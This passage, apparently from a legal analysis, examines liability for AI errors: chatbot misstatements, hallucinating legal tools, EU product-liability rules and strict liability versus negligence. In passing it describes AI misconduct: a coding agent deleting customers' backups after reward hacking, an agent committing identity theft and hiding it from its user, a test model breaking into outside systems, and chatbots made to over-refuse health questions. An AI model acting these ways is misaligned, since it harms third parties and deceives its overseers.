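In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body, was less willing to expect a user to check a chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket date. It linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

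The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

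The two results differ more because of the facts than because of the countries. Riehl suspected that the answer was false, while Moffatt believed it and spent money because of it. OpenAI's chatbot described somebody else's lawsuit, which it had told Riehl it could not read. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own policy, and the airline could easily have compared the chatbot's answers with its web page, so the error was probably not a residual one.

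*Moffatt* leaves open whether a deployer can rely on a disclaimer. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to produce them, so Rivers did not need to decide whether they would have protected it. He did decide that a link to the correct information was not enough to avoid liability, which weakens the position of a deployer whose only precaution is to tell customers to look elsewhere.

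### Doctors and lawyers who use models

A professional who uses a model is better able to catch its errors than Moffatt was. A lawyer can look up every case a model cites, and her profession expects her to. Restrepo and colleagues list ethics opinions from the American Bar Association and several states that direct lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before using it for clients. A vendor can therefore argue that the lawyer is a learned intermediary and that warning her fulfills the vendor's duty.

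Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) argue in *When the Tool Breaks* that vendors should not escape responsibility so easily. They start from an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court removed a poor defendant's lawyer in the middle of the appeal and denied the lawyer his fee. The lawyer had admitted that CoCounsel, a research tool sold by Thomson Reuters, had fabricated quotations and misdescribed cases. Nobody brought Thomson Reuters into any proceeding, although it had marketed the tool as reliable.

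They accept that a lawyer who fails to check the tool's output is at fault, but they would treat this as comparative fault, which divides the loss, rather than as a superseding cause, which would free the vendor from liability. They also argue that a vendor fails to warn adequately if it knows its tool's hallucination rate but markets the tool as reliable. They would deny the vendor the learned intermediary defence if its marketing discouraged lawyers from assessing the risk themselves. This last argument resembles the disputed exception for drug advertising, but it is stronger because the marketing misleads the intermediary herself.

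An ambitious proposal would hold vendors strictly liable for using generative AI in high-stakes legal research when a feasible alternative would fabricate nothing. Such an alternative seems realistic for quotations, which software can compare with the original text. It is harder to see how to guarantee that a model never misdescribes what a case decided. A client whose loss was purely financial would also face courts' usual reluctance to compensate such losses in tort.

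Doctors and nurses often find it harder than lawyers to check a model's answers. A lawyer can discover that a case is made up by looking for it in the law reports, but a plausible diagnosis may be wrong without contradicting any reference book. A doctor can also learn a drug's risks once and use that knowledge for many patients, whereas a model may be right fifty times and wrong the next. A professional should count as a learned intermediary only if the developer has told her how often the model fails at her kind of task, and if she has the time and the means to check its answers. A nurse who must approve a dose every thirty seconds would not qualify, because she has neither the time nor the means to check.

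### How a warning can reduce what a victim recovers

Even where a warning does not defeat a claim, it can reduce the award, because a jury may find the user partly at fault for ignoring it. The effect depends on the state. Suppose a user suffers a $100,000 loss and the jury finds her 49% at fault. Under pure comparative negligence, she recovers $51,000. Under contributory negligence, which a few states keep, she recovers nothing if she is at fault to any degree. Many states reduce the award by the victim's share of fault but bar recovery once that share reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, she still recovers $51,000, but she would recover nothing if the jury found her 50% at fault.

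Juries may also want to blame the AI system, which the law does not allow. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whom jurors blame instead. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four short cases: a voice-cloning scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the firm that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide it among the other three.

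In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them divided the fault in the manuscript case the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then reassigned the AI system's 15% in different ways.

| Juror's second answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the AI system's whole share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
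| Raises every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moves blame towards the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Across all four cases, 97 answers blamed the AI system. In 71 of them (73%), some of its share went to the victim, the user or both instead of the deployer. This count includes jurors who raised every share in proportion, which is how American courts usually divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay. The stricter measure does not count them, and by that measure blame shifted towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The victim's share rose in 13 of those.

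The jurors worked alone from a one-paragraph description, without hearing evidence or deliberating. In two of the cases, the researchers wrote the facts so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm, which gave jurors a good reason not to blame it. The study is therefore better evidence that blame can shift to victims than of how often this would happen in a real trial.

The weight-loss case is the most relevant to disclaimers. A user got a diet plan from an AI system and gave it to a friend with kidney problems, who was harmed. The AI system had recommended seeing a doctor. In the second round, jurors put 64% of the fault on the friend on average, although the researchers had designed the case to produce about 50%. One juror who put all the fault on the friend mentioned the recommendation. At 64%, the friend would recover nothing in a state with a 50% threshold. But the researchers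 did not test a version without the recommendation, so the result does not show how much difference it made.

Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), who defend companies in product cases, expect real juries to be much less impressed by warnings. In *USA Trends and Developments*, they describe an imagined trial in which the disclaimers "fade into the background" once the jury has seen internal documents about the company's choices. Their evidence is hypothetical too, but the mock jurors never saw such documents. A victim whose lawyers obtain them may do better than one who has only the conversation to show.

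Jurors seem unlikely to adjust the percentages of fault to help a victim. In a last round, Nguyen and colleagues taught some jurors a rule with a threshold and showed them what each division of fault would mean in dollars. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned about it. The researchers propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let the victim collect the whole award from either. This would help when blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

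### When a disclaimer is cheaper than a repair

According to the safety site Visual Expert, warnings are popular with businesses because they cost little, but they are highly unreliable and pass responsibility to the user. A notice that appears under every answer is easy to ignore because it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Adding more notices may make this worse. If a chatbot answered a question about a headache with a long list of risks, users would soon learn to scroll past it.

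AEI, an American think tank, views *Walters* more favourably, arguing that the ruling rewards companies for being open about their products' problems. The ruling does reward them for admitting that errors happen, but a developer gains little from publishing an error rate if a court accepts a general warning like the one in OpenAI's terms, which tell users that they "must evaluate Output for accuracy". A precise figure could even help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew of the danger.

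In the hospital dosing example, a disclaimer might replace a repair if it shifts enough of the fault to the hospital. A developer that leaves out the $1 million dose check faces $4 million a year in negligence claims. Suppose it tells nurses to verify every dose, juries respond by assigning part of the fault to the hospital, and each defendant pays only its own share. The developer then saves money by leaving the check out only if the hospital's share is above 75%. If the hospital's share is 60%, the developer pays $1.6 million, which is more than the check costs. If it is 80%, the developer pays $800,000, which is less.

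The rule against substituting warnings for safer designs does not fully prevent warnings from shifting fault to users, because it determines only whether the developer is liable, and the jury divides the fault afterwards. Joint and several liability would let the injured child collect everything from the developer, but the developer could then usually recover the hospital's share from the hospital. A court could limit the shift more directly by telling jurors to consider whether the user had a realistic chance of catching the error. A nurse who ignored a message that the dose was far below the usual range would then bear much more of the blame than one who had seen only the standard notice.

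## European liability for known but undetectable defects

An English court held that European law excuses a manufacturer only when nobody could have known that its product was dangerous. The excuse does not apply when experts knew that a few items were dangerous but had no way to tell which ones. Blood suppliers in England therefore had to compensate patients even for infections with a virus that no test could find at the time. Most American states, by contrast, shield blood suppliers from strict liability for infections.

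The European Product Liability Directive of 1985 requires member states to make a manufacturer liable, without proof of carelessness, if a product lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. European governments began discussing the directive after the thalidomide scandal. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which lawyers call the development risk defence. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew.

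### Infected blood

Doctors have known since the 1940s that transfusions can transmit hepatitis. Tests for hepatitis B prevented some of these infections in the 1970s, but by 1975 researchers had realised that another, unidentified agent was making patients ill. The American company Chiron identified it in the spring of 1988 as the hepatitis C virus, and the first test followed in 1989. England and Wales began screening donated blood on 1 September 1991, after which infections from transfusions almost stopped.

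In the High Court's *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), 114 patients claimed compensation for infections from March 1988 onwards, when the British law implementing the directive took effect. One was a boy who needed blood at seven after a road accident and later cleared the virus. Another was a woman who had routine surgery at 45 and eventually needed a liver transplant. The patients did not accuse the blood authorities of negligence.

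Mr Justice Burton rejected the authorities' argument that the public cannot be entitled to expect the unattainable. He held that people were entitled to expect clean blood, because doctors knew about the risk but rarely told patients, so the public had never accepted it. He refused to consider whether the authorities could have avoided the infections, what the precautions would have cost or how useful blood is, because he thought those questions would bring back the negligence trial that the directive was supposed to replace. He had already heard roughly twenty days of evidence on what a blood service should have done between 1988 and 1991.

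The authorities also relied on the development risk defence, because nobody could have found the virus in a particular bag. The argument depended on whether "the defect" meant the virus in one patient's bag, which no one could have discovered in early 1988, or the tendency of donated blood to carry this form of hepatitis, which scientists had discovered years earlier. Burton chose the second meaning. He held that once a risk is known, a producer that continues to supply the product does so at its own risk, even if, like a blood service, it is obliged to supply. A problem that spoils only an occasional item may qualify for the defence until information about it becomes accessible, but not afterwards.

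Courts elsewhere had divided on the point. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had refused the defence in a case about reusable fizzy-drink bottles, whose dangers were well known. A court in Amsterdam had accepted it for blood carrying HIV that tests could not yet detect. In Australia, where the defence was worded slightly differently, people who ate oysters contaminated with hepatitis A lost because nobody could have discovered the virus in those oysters. No higher English court reviewed Burton's reasoning. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the government chose not to appeal because it did not want to prolong the patients' uncertainty.

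### The hip implant cases

Later judges questioned Burton's rule that courts must ignore whether a danger was avoidable. In the High Court case *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016), the steel stem of Anthony Wilkes's artificial hip had broken after three years. DePuy, the maker, had tested stems of this type under heavier loads than the relevant standard required, and none had failed. Mr Justice Hickinbottom reasoned that safety is relative, since no effective medical product is free of risk. A court may therefore consider a product's benefits, its cost and how easily the maker could have reduced the danger. Nobody would call an ordinary car defective, for example, because it lacked bulletproof glass. He also gave weight to regulatory approval and to the surgeon's role as a learned intermediary, and he ruled against Wilkes.

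In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), patients complained that their metal-on-metal hips shed debris that could damage the surrounding tissue. Mrs Justice Andrews held that this tendency was not in itself a defect. Every artificial hip wears out if the patient lives long enough, so the patients had to show that theirs carried an abnormal risk of early failure. Henderson Chambers' *Success for Defendant in DePuy Pinnacle Metal on Metal hip litigation* (2018) reports that they had no reliable evidence of such a risk. Andrews thought Burton had been right to ignore avoidability in the infected blood case. But she would not make ignoring it a general rule, because a court might sometimes find that the public is not entitled to expect something scientifically impossible or prohibitively expensive.

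Both hip cases were about what counts as a defect, and neither changed Burton's reading of the development risk defence. A manufacturer that cannot use the defence may therefore still win by arguing that its product was not defective. This argument also helps the manufacturer with the burden of proof, since the claimant has to prove the defect, while the manufacturer has to prove the defence.

### Hallucinations and unforeseen behaviour

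Hallucination closely resembles hepatitis C in the blood supply of 1988, because developers can know how often answers are false without knowing which ones. On Burton's reading, the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have eliminated it. It therefore does not cover hallucination or most other residual errors, even though nobody knows how to eliminate them.

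The defence could cover behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Suppose a coding agent deletes customers' backups because it has learned that lower storage bills lead to better ratings, and no researcher had observed or predicted anything similar. The developer could plead that the defect was undiscoverable, but not after the first public report of such behaviour.

| Error | Did experts know of this kind of error? | Could anyone detect it in the single case? | Could the defence apply? |
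|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C in donated blood, early 1988 | Yes | No | No |
| An invented drug dose | Yes | Often not | No |
| A safeguard that fails against a new wording | Yes, in general terms | Rarely, before the first report | Probably not |
| Behaviour nobody had observed or predicted | No | No | Yes |
| The same behaviour after a public report | Yes | Perhaps | No |

Whether a risk counts as known depends largely on how broadly a court describes it, since experts already expect reward hacking in general but not the deletion of backups in particular. The blood case supports a fairly broad description, because Burton treated the risk as known from March 1988, two months before Chiron announced that it had identified the virus. A risk can therefore be known before anyone understands its cause. But there has to be some limit, because if it were enough to know that models sometimes misbehave,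 the defence would never protect an AI developer.

For hallucinations, the developer's better argument is that the model is not defective. Even Burton agreed that a known danger may not be a defect if the public is fully aware of it and accepts it. Many people know that chatbots make mistakes, and a court that followed *Wilkes* could also consider that nobody can build one that makes none. Such a court might well hold that a public chatbot is not defective for missing a blood clot that good doctors also miss.

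The argument is weaker for the hospital's dosing tool, because patients may know nothing about its error rate and people expect more of a medical product than of a general chatbot. The developer would probably have to pay the $1 million a year for the two injuries that the dose check misses under Burton's approach, but under *Wilkes* it might avoid paying by showing that the tool's benefits were large and that the remaining errors were very hard to prevent.

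### The 2024 directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) has since rewritten the EU's rules. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive expressly makes software a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It covers a free chatbot if a company supplies it commercially, but not open-source software that someone develops and supplies outside any commercial activity.

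This settles whether software is a product or a service, which American courts still dispute. But the directive's recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, exclude information such as the content of e-books and media files. A developer may argue that a wrong dose is only information. The patient can reply that an e-book's content is fixed in advance, while a model produces its answer by running, and that according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The patient's argument seems stronger, but courts have yet to decide the question.

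Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, which avoids the problem that the American consumer expectations test has with third parties. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, so a patient could not win merely by pointing to a rival model that hallucinates less.

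Warnings protect developers less than they did in *Walters*. Under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A chatbot's notice may still influence what the public expects, because it is part of how the developer presents the product. But terms of service cannot exclude or limit the developer's liability to an injured person.

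The directive also reduces the developer's advantage in shifting blame to a hospital. If a defective model and a nurse's carelessness together injure a child, the nurse's fault does not reduce what the developer owes. The same applies when someone manipulates a defective model into harming a third party. Only the fault of the injured person, or of somebody for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the award. The developer could still try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

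### Proving the defect

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

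- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A dose a hundred times too high might also count, but a plausible misdiagnosis would not.

The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one was likely but the technology is so complex that, despite the disclosure, she faces excessive difficulties in proving it. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its design makes proof difficult. The court can presume causation on the same terms, but this might still not help her if, as in the earlier example, a better design would have prevented only six of 16 injuries.

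The developer can rebut all these presumptions. They reduce the advantage the developer gets from holding the evidence, but they do not make every wrong answer a defect. A patient who proves that a model hallucinated has not proved that the public was entitled to expect that it would not hallucinate.

### When the developer keeps control

The 2024 directive keeps the development risk defence but changes the period it covers. Under the 1985 rule, a court considered what anyone could have known when the product went into circulation. The new rule also covers the time the product remained within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

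Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 and runs it on its own servers. In June, researchers discover that the model confuses two drugs whenever a patient mentions a certain rare disease. In September, the mistake injures someone. The developer could have argued under the old rule that nobody could have discovered the problem in January. That argument would probably not be enough under the new rule, because the developer still controlled the model in June and could have acted on the discovery. The directive does not specifically address a patient injured in March, before the discovery. It would be odd to hold later discoveries against the developer, but a court will have to decide. A developer that lets people download a model and cannot update their copies probably loses control of it at release.

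A separate defence protects manufacturers whose products became defective only after release, but it is unavailable if the defect was caused by software within the manufacturer's control or by a missing safety update. If an update made the model worse at calculating doses, its developer could not avoid liability by proving that the original version was sound. This restriction does not apply to the development risk defence.

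Under one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the resulting harm, which could make the defence much less useful to AI developers. The law firm Pinsent Masons concludes that unpredictability will not be a defence for an AI system. The recital concerns the test for defects, and this is a sensible reading of that test. But the development risk defence applies to products that are already defective, and the directive contains no exception for AI, so the developer of the agent that deleted backups could still plead it. The claimant would reply that the developer knew its model could behave unexpectedly, and the parties would again be disputing how broadly to describe a risk.

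Member states can also remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the 1985 directive, and states may keep such rules if they notify the European Commission. They may introduce new rules only for specific categories of product, and only if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could, for example, make developers of medical AI liable even for dangers that nobody could have discovered. On other points, states generally may not be stricter or more lenient than the new directive.

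### Losses that the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The woman who received harmful advice about her medicine could therefore claim for her injury and the earnings she lost because of it.

Under the directive, the owner of the server that a coding agent wiped could claim for lost family photographs, unless she could restore them from a backup at no cost. She could not claim for data that she used for work, even if she also used them privately, and a company could not claim for lost customer records. Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes.

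The list does not include damage to reputation or pure economic loss, and the recitals expressly exclude pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination. The job applicant whom a chatbot falsely described as a convicted criminal therefore has no claim under the directive for the damage to his reputation or the loss of the job. He might have one if the accusation caused a psychological illness that a doctor could certify. Jake Moffatt could not claim for his overpriced air tickets either. For these losses, both men would have to rely on other national laws, such as those on defamation, contract or negligence.

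### National laws and the abandoned AI directive

Many member states have been slow to pass laws implementing the directive. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (Jones Day, 2026) reports that about a third had published draft bills by June 2026. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November and that the government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. A directive does not by itself create claims against private companies, so a patient in a late country may have to sue under the old law for the time being. The old law will also continue to apply to models already on the market by 9 December, until an update or continued learning changes a model so substantially that it counts as a new product.

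Great Britain is outside the European Union and keeps its 1987 statute, which courts applied in the blood and hip cases. Northern Ireland has to adopt the new rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

The European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people bring negligence claims under national law by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It could have helped them recover losses that the product directive excludes. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

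Some politicians want to revive the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament is divided. One Green member argued that a dangerous product isn't innovative, using the example of a phone charger that explodes in the house.

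## Negligence or strict liability for the errors that remain

In the hospital dosing example, the developer installs the same $1 million dose check under negligence and strict liability. The number of injuries can still differ between the two rules, because they also affect how many answers the developer sells. Negligence law governs how carefully a firm does something, while strict liability also influences how much of it the firm does. The economist Steven Shavell first developed this point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

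### Care and levels of activity

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a driver whose trips each cost him $50 in care and do $70 of expected harm to other people (the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss). Society gains from a trip only if it is worth more than $120 to him. Under strict liability, he pays for the harm, so he skips trips worth less than $120. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for accidents, so he will make a trip worth only $80 to him.

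The dosing tool works the same way. Once the developer has installed the check, each answer costs the developer $1 in precautions and patients $1 in expected injuries. Suppose a hospital would pay $1.50 for help with a routine calculation that its nurses can do safely themselves. Under negligence, the developer can sell that answer at a profit if running costs are small. Under strict liability, it would have to charge at least $2, so the nurses would do the calculation themselves.

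Strict liability can also improve care, because under negligence courts can judge only the precautions they know about and can assess. Shavell mentions a construction firm that keeps using an old crane because nobody could easily prove that it needed a new one. A strictly liable firm would replace the crane if doing so cost less than the accidents a new one would prevent. An AI developer makes many such choices. For example, it decides how long to search for rare failures before a release, and an outsider can hardly tell whether it stopped too soon.

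Negligence has the corresponding advantage for victims' conduct, because people who know they will bear their own losses have a financial reason to be careful and limit their exposure. Shavell thinks this usually matters less, because injurers have more ways to reduce risk and nobody wants to be hurt, whoever pays. He makes an exception for property damage. A company that expected full compensation for a wiped server might make fewer backups, although a court could reduce its award for carelessness. The child in the hospital could have done nothing to protect herself, so this argument does not apply to her. It has some force for a chatbot user, who decides how often to ask and whether to check the answer.

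### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for some activities, whether or not the defendant sold a product. The standard example is blasting with dynamite. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
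- It is not in common usage.

Courts read "common" broadly. Driving is common because a large part of the community does it. An activity carried out by a single company can also be common if its effects are widespread, such as supplying gas through pipes that run through a whole town. Courts have treated running a dam, transporting hazardous substances and setting off fireworks as common. Shavell considers it a mistake to exempt common activities from strict liability, because a dangerous activity does not become safer when more people take it up. He found no such exemption in any other country, and he traces it to the advisers who worked on the first Restatement in 1938.

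Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants courts to treat the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, argues that training and deploying it are clearly uncommon because they take so much computing power. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as more developers, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous abilities. The gas company example is also a problem for Weil, because a court could find that the most advanced models are widespread even though only a few firms train them.

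Courts have also generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them. According to a comment in the Restatement, the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not their sale. A developer could rely on this distinction when a criminal misuses its model, but its argument would be weaker when its coding agent wipes a stranger's server without being asked to.

In July 2026 it emerged that a model OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several other services. Porcaro argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that the incident calls for strict liability, because advanced models create a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for risks of injury and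 property damage, not data theft or financial loss. By his account, OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. A negligence claim might therefore also succeed, which makes the incident weak evidence of a risk that remains despite reasonable care.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for strict liability on the grounds that developers themselves admit they do not know what their technology can do. That admission is a reason to treat a new and powerful model as dangerous, but a much weaker reason to treat a dosing tool that way when its developer has measured its error rate.

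### Failures that no known precaution would prevent

Weil's main argument in *Your AI Breaks It?* is that courts take a narrow view of a defendant's conduct in negligence cases. He imagines running someone over in an SUV. A court would ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to be equally narrow with AI and to ask only whether a developer followed established safety practices. But even the best practices known may not be good enough, and the responsible course may then be to withhold the model.

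In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) adds that strict liability matters most for third parties. Developers have some commercial reason to protect users, who can switch to a competitor if they get hurt, but third parties have no such influence. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for these cases. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities through fake emails and hides this from the user. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would have been a tort had a person done it, and if neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct.

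Weil put the point more strongly in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. Ramakrishnan quotes its claim that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil concludes that negligence law cannot deal with these failures, because a court could not name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have chosen not to release the model. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, and courts have reasoned this way in other contexts. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people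 cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts would not question a driver's choice of a longer, prettier route. But he attributes this to social norms that tolerate the ordinary risks of driving, and no such norm protects the release of a dangerous AI system.

No developer in the cases Ramakrishnan reviewed had argued that such behaviour was impossible to prevent. This suggests that defence lawyers expect juries to respond badly to the argument, but it doesn't show that judges would reject it, since few such cases had got beyond the early stages by the summer of 2026.

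Which of the two is right depends on the error, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a coding agent is worth $5 million a year to its users and has a 1% chance each year of shutting down a hospital network, at a cost of $2 billion. Even though nobody knows how to make the agent safer, releasing it is negligent, because the expected harm of $20 million a year is four times the benefit and the developer could have waited. Ramakrishnan is right about serious risks of this kind.

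Suppose the dosing tool is also worth $5 million a year. With the dose check, its safety measures cost $1 million and it still causes $1 million of harm. Releasing it is clearly reasonable, so the two injured patients have no negligence claim. Weil is right that only strict liability would cover such errors. But the rule he wants to use probably would not cover them either, since two injuries in a million answers are hardly a "highly significant" risk. The patients would need some form of strict product liability.

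His proposal makes the most difference where an activity is very dangerous but still worthwhile, as blasting is. A careful blasting firm does nothing wrong, but it must still compensate the people its debris hits. If a powerful coding agent did $500 million of good a year and caused $20 million of expected harm to strangers, releasing it would be reasonable, so only strict liability would compensate the strangers.

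Both arguments have weak points. The claim in *Lance* required the drug to be too harmful for anyone to use, and a general-purpose model will nearly always help somebody. The Restatement acknowledges that negligence claims against a whole activity are uncommon, and that a judge may dismiss a claim that it was careless to make a product at all. A victim would do better to argue that the developer should have withheld one function, such as deleting files without permission. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities also requires a foreseeable risk, so if nobody could have predicted even the general kind of behaviour, victims relying on Weil's argument could lose too.

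### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan worries that strictly liable developers would hold back functions that mostly benefit other people, and he extends this worry to individual answers. He imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a widely available medicine. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm himself, so it might make the model refuse far more often than is good for the public. A negligence rule would align the developer's interest with the public's, because it would have to pay only when giving the information was unjustified.

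This could happen with the earlier health chatbot, which declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a useful answer is worth $20 to the user and earns the developer $2, while a serious injury costs $500,000. Suppose also that courts correctly treat a threshold of 0.75 as the careful setting, and hold a negligent developer liable only for the injuries that this setting would have prevented.

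| Threshold | Net benefit to society | Developer's profit under negligence | Developer's profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$2 million | −$15.2 million | −$18.2 million |
| 0.5 | $9 million | −$3.3 million | −$6.3 million |
| 0.75 | $12 million | $1.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| 0.9 | $8 million | $1 million | −$1 million |
| Refuses every health question | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, the developer chooses a setting of 0.75, which is also best for society. Under strict liability, the developer loses money at every setting, so it makes the chatbot refuse all health questions, and society loses the $12 million.

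This result depends on the developer earning $2 an answer. If it earned more than $4, it would choose 0.75 under either rule. Weil argues that when the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, customers should be willing to pay higher prices that cover the liability. A hospital could probably pay those prices, but many users of a free chatbot could not. Some of the benefit also goes to people who are not customers, such as the family of a user who recognises a stroke in time.

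The medicine example also assumes a stricter rule than Weil's, which would cover only harms that arise from a model's inherent dangers, not every harm an answer contributed to. Ramakrishnan considers limiting strict liability to especially dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, but objects that the line would be hard to draw. A model that finds flaws in software helps criminals break in, but it also helps companies repair the flaws first. Once many models have this ability, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers, yet strict liability would still be based only on the attacks.

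Shavell would answer the objection by combining strict liability with subsidies, so that a firm pays for the harm it does and receives money for the good. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the model refuses. A developer that received $10 million a year from the government would still lose $1.5 million by answering health questions at the best setting and nothing by refusing them. The subsidy would have to depend on the answers. In the example, $3 for each useful answer would be enough, but an agency would have to decide which answers were useful, and do the same for every other use of the model. Ramakrishnan doubts that legislators would pass such a scheme or that anyone could run it well.

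Negligence can also cause excessive refusals, because courts make mistakes and a developer that expects to lose cases it should win will make its model too cautious. Judges can limit this by dismissing weak claims early, which Ramakrishnan recommends. They have less room to dismiss claims early under strict liability, because the developer's reasons for answering are irrelevant.

### Losses larger than the company

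A company cannot pay out more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a $1 trillion loss, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of a $5 trillion loss. The table adds the assumptions that the developer is worth $800 billion and that the riskier release earns it an extra $2 billion.

| | Safer release | Riskier release |
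|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Extra profit | $0 | $2 billion |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Expected payment under negligence, if only the riskier release is careless | $0 | $8 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose 1% of $800 billion either way, so it takes the extra $2 billion in profit and exposes the public to $40 billion more in expected harm. Under negligence, the safer release saves the developer $8 billion in expected payments, more than the profit it gives up. Even if the jury's verdict is uncertain, the developer will choose the safer release if doing so lowers its chance of being found negligent by more than 25 percentage points, because 25% of $8 billion is $2 billion.

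The drawback is that the victims of the safer release would get nothing. Under strict liability they would share $800 billion, or 80 cents for every dollar lost.

Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows that negligence does not always solve the problem. A developer worth $5 billion can choose among three sets of safety measures against a $200 billion catastrophe. Each amount in the last three columns is the cost of the measures plus the developer's expected payment. If the developer is liable, its expected payment is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion.

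| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total under strict liability | Total if courts require advanced measures | Total if courts require comprehensive measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

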